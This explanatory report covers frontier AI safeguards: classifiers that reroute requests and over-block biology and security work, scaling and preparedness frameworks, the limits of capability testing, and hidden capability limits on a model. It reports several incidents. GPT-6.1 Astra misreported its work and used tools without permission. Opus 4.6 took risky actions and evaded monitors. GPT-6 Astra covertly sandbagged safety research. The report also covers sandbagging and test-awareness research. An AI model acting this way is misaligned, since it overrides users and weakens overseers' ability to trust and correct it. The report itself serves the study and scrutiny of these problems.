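Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights. Anthropic kept the dangerous skills in those weights and restricted who could use them. The system passes some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model and tells the user whenever it does. This rerouting covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic argues that an answer from a capable older model is far better for the user than a refusal. Fable 5 also had undisclosed limits on AI development work.

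The classifiers have to check a lot of traffic quickly, so Anthropic uses two stages. For Opus 5, Anthropic says a small program called a probe examines the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe flags something, a separate language model reviews the exchange, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

Rerouting a request only helps if the second model is less dangerous than the first. The scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 show a large difference in cybersecurity, but the difference in biology is less clear. At launch, Fable 5 rerouted biology requests to Opus 4.8, but by August it was rerouting them to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as less capable in biology. Yet in July Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and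 did slightly better on some. It still considered Mythos 5 stronger because of other evidence. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards against requests about such weapons, so the protection does not depend entirely on the difference in capability between the models.

### How much ordinary work gets blocked?

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average over all users, including people who never ask about biology or security. If working biologists accounted for 300 of 10,000 sessions, and the classifier rerouted all of those sessions and no others, the overall rate would be only 3%.

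Anthropic later wrote that it chose to launch Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked", knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The decision may have been reasonable for Anthropic's customers as a group, but biologists lost most of the new model's value to them so that programmers and office workers could have it sooner.

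On August 7 Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier whose rules describe harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests it reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should benefit most, and doctors can get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The 85% figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining reroutings are mistaken.

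Many of those requests are hard even for a person to classify. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began with components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it blocks research that is probably legitimate, but the examples also show how much useful work such a policy can affect.

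Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifier to block some requests that are likely to be harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". A user who gets just past the margin will probably reach only harmless material, while a narrower filter would leave the same user much closer to something dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

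Anthropic then had to tighten the filter further. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. This also led to brief US export controls on the model. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, several could identify the same flaws and all could write the demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic conceded that it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

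If weaker models could do the same work, blocking it on Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could use those models instead. Anthropic therefore has to justify the block by the margin's other function, which is to make more serious breaches harder. That justification is plausible, but Anthropic's own comparison suggests that some programmers lost time on blocked requests that posed almost no additional danger.

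Opus 5 has looser rules that let users look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Its safeguards still block users from looking for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have nothing else to examine. Anthropic admits that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

Anthropic measured the change by sampling security-related conversations with older models, having a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and testing how often each set of classifiers would block them. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, while catching nearly as many harmful requests. This test comes closest to measuring wrongly blocked work directly, though it depends on the language model's judgment about what is defensive.

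Anthropic's lowest published refusal rates come from a test that left out the classifiers it uses in its products. Anthropic found that when developers used the models directly and without added instructions, Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless but sensitive questions and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. In June, a classifier could therefore have blocked almost all of a biologist's reasonable questions, even though the model itself would have refused almost none of them.

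Fable 5's business customers also gave up some privacy. Anthropic requires all traffic on models at this level to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks spread over many requests and find mistaken blocks. It promises not to train new models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it.

### Who can get the restrictions lifted?

Anthropic lets researchers apply for access with fewer restrictions. In April it opened a Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 for people who look for vulnerabilities or do penetration testing, which means attacking an organization's systems with permission to test its defenses. On Opus 5, approved users can look for flaws that companies pay outsiders to report, and verify what they find. Anthropic says the exemption for penetration testing is for enterprise customers, so an independent tester may not be able to get it.

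Access for biologists started more slowly. In June Anthropic planned to give a few researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says offers professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

This is a fairly good answer for a laboratory with a recognized name and staff to handle the application. It is less helpful to a student, a hobbyist maintaining a small piece of software, or a researcher with an urgent problem. They are harder to vet, and a program that approved them easily would be easier for an attacker to deceive. The company also decides who qualifies, and it had been expanding access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government.

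Opus 5 wrote working exploits in only 52.4% of the Firefox attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. If the omitted training accounts for some of that difference, it made Opus 5 less capable for defenders as well as attackers, and approving a penetration tester's application does not restore the lost capability.

### Delaying a training run

A developer can also limit capabilities by training the next model later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers it neither feasible nor desirable to stop AI development, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The essay appeared on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

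Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and the security protecting its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he was prepared to extend the delay.

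The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep using existing models and improving their methods, and will presumably start the January run with better methods than they had in November.

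Amodei announced a second measure, which may matter more than a one-time delay because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. For the first 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

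Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model as Lifland and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the shortest that Amodei proposed for legislation. They explain that during a wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their estimate does not independently support Lifland's, because both depend on the same assumptions about how AI research speeds up. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged 14 days inadequate without using a forecasting model, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

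These estimates are a fair way to judge whether Anthropic is slowing the race, and by that measure the pretraining delay does almost nothing. But they don't measure how well the delay served its stated purpose. Six weeks of security work could make the weights much harder to steal even if the next model is just as capable and is delayed by only a few days. To judge whether it did, an outsider would need to know what the company improved in those weeks and whether it would have started the January run without the improvements.

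One reader of the LessWrong post doubted that the pause was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause, and a third pointed to more demanding steps, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The doubt is reasonable because the public can't see Anthropic's training schedule.

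### Other developers

Other companies have endorsed slowing down. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay on the subject within a day of its publication in September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had objected to the idea two days earlier. It is much easier for a company to agree that the industry should slow down than to delay its own training run, especially if each company expects the others to do the same.

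OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss is a closer parallel to Anthropic's training choices. Because gpt-oss is open-weight, OpenAI could not have relied on rerouting requests or limiting access to vetted users. OpenAI therefore had more reason than Anthropic to limit what the model learned. It also had less opportunity to correct a mistake after release.

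## How do test results decide a release, and how far can they be trusted?

OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss after publishing it, so the decision to publish had to rest on what its staff had learned beforehand. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they make such decisions. Each framework sets out which dangers the company looks for, how much skill it considers too much, and how it will respond to a model that reaches that level. Applying a framework requires someone to make a judgment at almost every step.

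### From a threat to a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases capability thresholds on threats. One threat is that a person with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, uses a model to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold for this threat if it can "significantly help" such people make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them. A separate threshold covers new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

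Testers can't test for either skill directly without helping people build a weapon, so they use substitutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used virology tasks, computational biology problems and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. It also ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

To elicit skills that refusals might hide, Anthropic also tested "helpful-only" versions of Opus 4.6, which lacked the training to refuse. It tested versions saved at different points in training too. Some did better at biology and others at cybersecurity or independent work, and Anthropic counted the highest score any version achieved. This is cautious because the released model may be weaker than the versions that earned those scores.

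Three specialist teams then wrote up the findings, and a fourth team criticized their report. The final decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next thresholds for weapons or for automated AI research, and released it with the protections Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3. These include security controls against theft of the weights and classifiers that block dangerous biology requests.

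A mistake at any point in this chain can produce the wrong decision. For example, the virology tasks may leave out the step that stops most would-be attackers, or the testers may not get the model to perform at its best. Even if the scores are accurate, two executives still have to decide what "significantly" means.

### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI has to have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

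Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Staff run "early warning" tests and set the alert level below each threshold, so that they have time to respond before a model reaches it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Misuse (including weapons and cyberattacks), automated AI research, misalignment |
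| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| What they must judge | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether the argument for safety is adequate |

None of these judgments has a number attached, and in each company the people who make them also answer for its commercial success. As a partial check, Anthropic's policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. If their case for going ahead rests largely on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and the trust must both approve.

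That provision has mattered more since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow those industry recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research.

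Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but the company could have foreseen it in 2023, when it also had competitors. The new policy still includes a promise to delay, but only under narrow conditions. One is that Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. That condition may never hold, since the leading companies are usually only months apart.

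*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, points out that OpenAI did not explain its capability tests in detail and had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide quickly how to respond to one. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity skills in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinions.

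OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required its strictest security for work involving Astra and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company was responding partly to Astra and partly to another of its unreleased models, which had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

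OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold, which is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm. But the company designed much of its response after the warning came. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework. There was also a dispute about who would apply it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

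### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's ability to attack computer systems. Those organizations used it to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the published list of changes since April does not include the removal of one. A revision dated April 2 did clarify that the company could pause development or deployment whenever it thought this appropriate.

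Anthropic therefore had to justify the restriction with evidence about this particular model. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public part of that evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear.

Attackers depend on exploits more than defenders do, so the review supports Anthropic's caution. It gives less support to the hope that defenders would benefit greatly from having the model first. But exploits help defenders decide which repairs are urgent, and Project Glasswing's partners could have gained a lot from that alone.

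The seven-month figure also gives a rough idea of how much time a restriction could gain. If the old trend continued, an ordinary frontier model would match Mythos Preview at writing exploits by about November. Anthropic waited only until June to sell Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with classifiers around it.

The decision still looks reasonable, because an unnecessary restriction would do far less harm than a premature release. If Anthropic overestimated the danger, most customers waited about two months for a better model. If it had underestimated the danger and released the model without strong safeguards, attackers could have used it against software that nobody had yet repaired. However, a company could make the same argument about almost any new model. A published threshold for cyberattacks would show which test results justify a restriction and which do not.

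### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had explained that at first only a group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

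Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. But it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

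These faults concern the model's propensities. OpenAI's thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement apply to capabilities, so they would not have stopped a release over these faults. Capability still matters, because people leave a more capable model to work alone for longer. They then have fewer chances to catch it overstepping and rely more on its own account of what it did.

Anthropic had reported a similar fault in Opus 4.6, which sometimes took risky actions on a computer without asking the user first. Opus 4.6 had also become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting monitoring software. Anthropic decided that neither finding was serious enough to affect the release. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter after a difficult summer, but the public descriptions of the two models are not precise enough to tell.

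Jain's comparison with the predecessor implies that a new model should be at least as trustworthy as the one it replaces. This standard is easy to apply and guards against gradual decline, but if the older model was already too deceptive, an equally deceptive successor would pass.

Cancelling the release was also a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI because it had recent products to sell and expected its next models to be more capable still. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Even so, Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, and the cancelled model was better than OpenAI's best at some tasks.

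On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving part of this scrutiny earlier. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers prepare them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wants developers to write one before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in older industries.

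### What fifty failures prove

Both decisions followed alarming results. Reassuring results are harder to interpret, because a model may fail a test by chance.

Suppose that a model succeeds at a certain attack in 2% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and n is the number of attempts, then:

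P(no success) = (1 − p)^n

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task on 2% of attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no success and missing a skill the model has. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of succeeding at least once.

By the usual statistical standard, 50 failures in a row can't rule out a success rate as high as 5.8%, because a model with that rate would still fail all 50 attempts 5% of the time. The tester would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the 2% model succeed at least once. Running that many is practical for a short question but difficult for a simulated attack that takes many hours. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Opus 5 ten attempts at one simulated company network. A model with a 2% success rate would fail all ten about 82% of the time.

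The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong. A model might always break into one of 50 programs and never into the other 49. Its average success rate is also 2%, but 200 attempts on one randomly chosen program are no more likely to work than a single attempt. An attacker who needs to break into a specific program gains nothing by repeating the attempt, while one who would accept any target only has to try each program once. Testers can find out whether success depends on the target by spreading attempts over many targets and reporting the results for each.

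Repeated attempts help an attacker only if he can recognize a success. With software this is usually easy, because an exploit either works or doesn't. In biology a wrong instruction may look as plausible as a correct one, and telling them apart could take weeks in a laboratory, so an attacker with 200 answers might still have to test each one. Sending 200 suspicious requests to a closed model may well attract the developer's attention, but the developer can't see requests to an open-weight model that the attacker runs on his own computer.

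### Getting the model's best work

The calculation treats p as fixed, but p depends on how well the testers use the model. A better prompt or a few more tools might raise the success rate from 2% to 20%. In that case, the 50 failures would have shown mainly that the testers used the model badly.

In a review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as producing several answers and keeping the best ("best-of-N") or asking the model to reason step by step before answering. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result. It may have been right, since those models were much weaker than today's, but these techniques were among the first things a moderately skilled user would have tried.

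Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to make elicitation measurable. It set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a safety buffer, which meant a model had to be well short of a threshold before Anthropic treated further scaling as safe. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. It said that nobody could yet predict accurately how large the buffer should be, and that testers should instead match the effort they expected from a real adversary. That is a better aim, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company imagined a determined enough adversary, whereas they could check whether it had used 1% of compute.

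The quality of test results also depends on how much time testers have. Anthropic's original policy required a round of tests every three months, and the company finished one round three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made teams favor frequent testing over thorough testing. The longer interval allows better testing, but a model can improve for longer before anyone tests it again.

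Commercial deadlines create similar pressure. If a company plans to release a new model every few weeks, as OpenAI did in September, testers may have to leave out an uplift trial that takes months. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic now publishes its broadest assessments, called Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than with each release. This gives the writers more time, but a significantly more capable model must still get its own analysis when it goes on sale.

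### When the tests become too easy

Many capability tests give a clear answer only when the model fails them. For instance, Anthropic gave a model short research tasks to show that it could not replace a junior researcher. A model that reliably fails those tasks, even with good elicitation, almost certainly can't do the whole job. But a model that passes them might still be unable to do the job, which also requires working for months, noticing mistakes and cooperating with colleagues.

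By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the short tasks, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could do this, even with improvements expected soon.

The employees knew the work well, so their agreement is some evidence. But there were only 16 of them, and all worked for the company that wanted to sell the model. The threshold in the question was also extreme. A model that could do nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job would still have received 16 negative answers, even though it would already have changed the pace of research considerably.

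Anthropic acknowledged that these assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. As with OpenAI's response to Astra, taking precautions early made it less important to know exactly where the threshold lay.

The company has since redefined the threshold. Under the July version of the policy, the threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and better methods each improve models threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would contain two such gains, or 81-fold.

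The July revision also covers the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but progress from other sources slows, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because a steady overall pace gives no strong reason to expect a sudden acceleration. That is a fair definition of runaway progress, but it means AI could be doing a large share of the company's research before the threshold required any additional protection. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the wording twice since the February rewrite.

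### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test can produce misleading results. It might act more carefully on a test of behavior than it would with a real customer, or deliberately perform below its ability on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

Artificial tests are often easy for a model to recognize because the companies, people and files in them are invented. More realistic tests help, but it is hard to prove that a model did not recognize one, because its written reasoning may not show that it did.

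For Opus 4.6, Anthropic researchers identified internal activity associated with the idea of being tested, suppressed it, and reran some of the tests, including those for deception, flattery and knowledge of biology. Only someone with access to the model's weights can run this experiment. If a model behaves worse when this activity is suppressed, its original score was probably too favorable. If nothing changes, that is mildly reassuring, though the researchers may have missed part of the relevant activity or disturbed something else.

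Models can also underperform outside tests of dangerous skills. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. The 10% score alone would have looked like ordinary weakness, so testers need matched versions of a task to find such a gap.

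The policies have begun to account for this. Anthropic says that once AI systems do much of the work behind a safety assessment, reviewers should consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence. This standard is demanding because the staff most able to check thousands of test records will probably want to use a model to do it.

### Improvements after release

Even an excellent test can't include tools that nobody has built yet. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that improvements outside the model, such as new tools, will therefore make testing before release less and less informative.

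Extra computation can make a small model perform like a larger one. For example, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched larger reasoning models such as a version of OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. An attacker who can get the same result from an open model doesn't need to break the safeguards on a closed one.

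The software around a model, often called scaffolding, spreads even more easily. It might divide a task among several copies of the model, give them tools and have them check each other's work. Finding a good arrangement takes time and money, but anyone can copy it afterwards. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complicated system around Anthropic's Claude Code in the fall of 2025 and used it for espionage. Restricted assets, such as classified data about software flaws, could produce larger gains but for far fewer people. Testers can hardly measure this effect because they don't have the assets either.

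A reasonable objection, which Goemans and colleagues discuss, is that the base model may still determine what is possible, since most of the impressive systems built around models used ones at or near the frontier. Mythos 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's exploit tests also suggests this. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the best models remain the most dangerous, low-cost improvements to weaker ones increase the number of people who can do serious harm. Both claims can be true, so a developer still learns a lot by testing the base model but should not treat the result as permanent.

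Some of the remedies improve testing itself. Developers could test what a person with a given amount of money and time could get from a model, rather than look for its absolute limit. They could work with outside testers and with national security agencies, which have assets that companies lack. They could also forecast how much a model will gain after release. Forecasting looks most promising for gains from extra computation, which follow fairly regular patterns, and least promising for gains from restricted assets, whose effect is hard to measure even now.

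Other remedies place duties on people besides the model's developer. A company that builds a hacking tool much more capable than the model inside it could test that tool and add its own safeguards. Regulators could supervise a developer's reporting channels and review committees as well as its individual models. Goemans and colleagues concede that such supervision may favor established companies or become a paperwork exercise, and that it does little about open-weight models. Cloud companies could watch for unusual patterns of computation, though privacy law and cost may prevent this. Society can also prepare for some misuse, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive.

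The most practical proposal is to keep testing after release. Developers could follow public leaderboards, research papers and code-sharing sites, and retest their models when someone finds a better way to use them. After a bad result, the developer of a closed model can make its classifier stricter, limit access or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can only warn people, so it has more reason to make sure the model is well below any dangerous threshold before publishing the weights.

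## Why is it hard for outsiders to check these decisions?

A developer that retests its own closed model can switch off the safeguards, look at the model's internal activity and consult the training records. An outsider usually sees only the model's answers. If an independent researcher gives a newly released model 50 difficult security tasks and it solves none, she can work out how likely that result is by chance, but she can't tell from the score why the model failed. There are at least six possible explanations, and each requires different evidence.

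| Why the model failed | What would identify the cause | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It never learned the skill | The training corpus and the list of post-training tasks; slow progress when someone fine-tunes the model on the skill | The developer; anyone can try fine-tuning an open-weight model |
| The developer removed the skill | Records of unlearning; a copy of the model saved beforehand | The developer |
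| The model is refusing | An open refusal; a much higher score from a version without refusal training | The user sees an open refusal; the developer has the other version |
| A safeguard is weakening the answers | Logs of blocked, altered or rerouted requests; a score with the safeguards off | The developer; the user too, if the system gives notice |
| The testers used the model badly | The prompts, tools and number of attempts; a higher score after more effort | Whoever ran the test; anyone with access can try harder |
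| The model is deliberately underperforming | A gap between matched versions of a task; internal activity; a sudden jump after brief training | The developer, or anyone with the weights |

The cause matters because a blocked skill is much easier to recover than one the model never learned, as with the three chess assistants. The failures can also have several causes, so a refusal in one answer doesn't explain the other 49 failures.

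The developer of a closed model has the best evidence in nearly every row of the table. For example, Anthropic said it had tried to lower Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity skills during training, but an outsider can't tell whether the model scores poorly on a particular task because Anthropic removed the skill, because the model lacked practice, or for some other reason. Open weights help because anyone can fine-tune the model and measure how quickly a skill appears, but they rarely show what the model learned from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

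Safeguards also complicate public rankings. Mozilla notes that a prominent ranking scores Claude Fable 5 as a deployed system, including rerouted answers. In September, an open model was two points behind Fable 5 on that ranking at 30% of the price. That is the right comparison for a customer choosing between products, but it could understate the gap between open models and Fable 5's underlying capability, depending on how many test questions the system rerouted.

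Even developers can't always tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. When Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, the model still tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks. The company thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic could at least investigate the problem, but a customer who received the same poor answers would have had little reason to suspect that the model was underperforming on purpose.

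Deliberate underperformance is the hardest explanation to confirm. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that testers could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from ordinary ones. Further training exposed hidden ability but sometimes improved the ordinary models too. Testers without the weights have even less evidence. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) explores a statistical test they could use, which requires only a series of scores, but such a test depends on assumptions about how a model would behave if it were deliberately underperforming.

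### Fable 5's undisclosed limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. In one paragraph of the card, the company disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness for people developing frontier language models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic's examples of affected work were building pretraining software and systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips.

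Unlike the rerouting of biology and cybersecurity requests, the safeguards for this work would "not be visible to the user", Anthropic wrote. Fable 5 would still answer, only less effectively. Anthropic named three ways to do this:

- Software could modify the prompt that the model receives.
- Engineers could use a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.
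- They could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training a small number of weights.

These limits applied while people were using the model. Fable 5 still had the skills after training and could use them on any request that the safeguards did not flag. Anthropic publicly disclosed the policy in the system card, but users received no notice when a request triggered a limit, so they could not tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt.

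Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. For those organizations, the affected share could be large. If exactly 0.1% of organizations sent all the affected requests, and each used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. The share would be lower if they used the model much more than average, as AI developers may well do.

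The suspicion could also spread well beyond the affected requests. Fable 5 makes ordinary mistakes, and any AI researcher who knew about the policy would wonder whether a bad answer was one of them or a result of the policy. An outside evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research would have the same problem, because a realistic test might look just like the work Anthropic wanted to limit.

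Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected researchers' reactions, many of them angry. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while power became more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared the limits would hamper people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's.

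Some of these objections are to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Howard's objection would apply equally to a visible block. Neyshabur's depends on how precisely the safeguards worked. Anthropic said the safeguards were aimed narrowly at frontier development and should not affect most AI research, which may have been true. But a cancer researcher could not know whether the safeguards had flagged her work by mistake, so she could not have reported the error.

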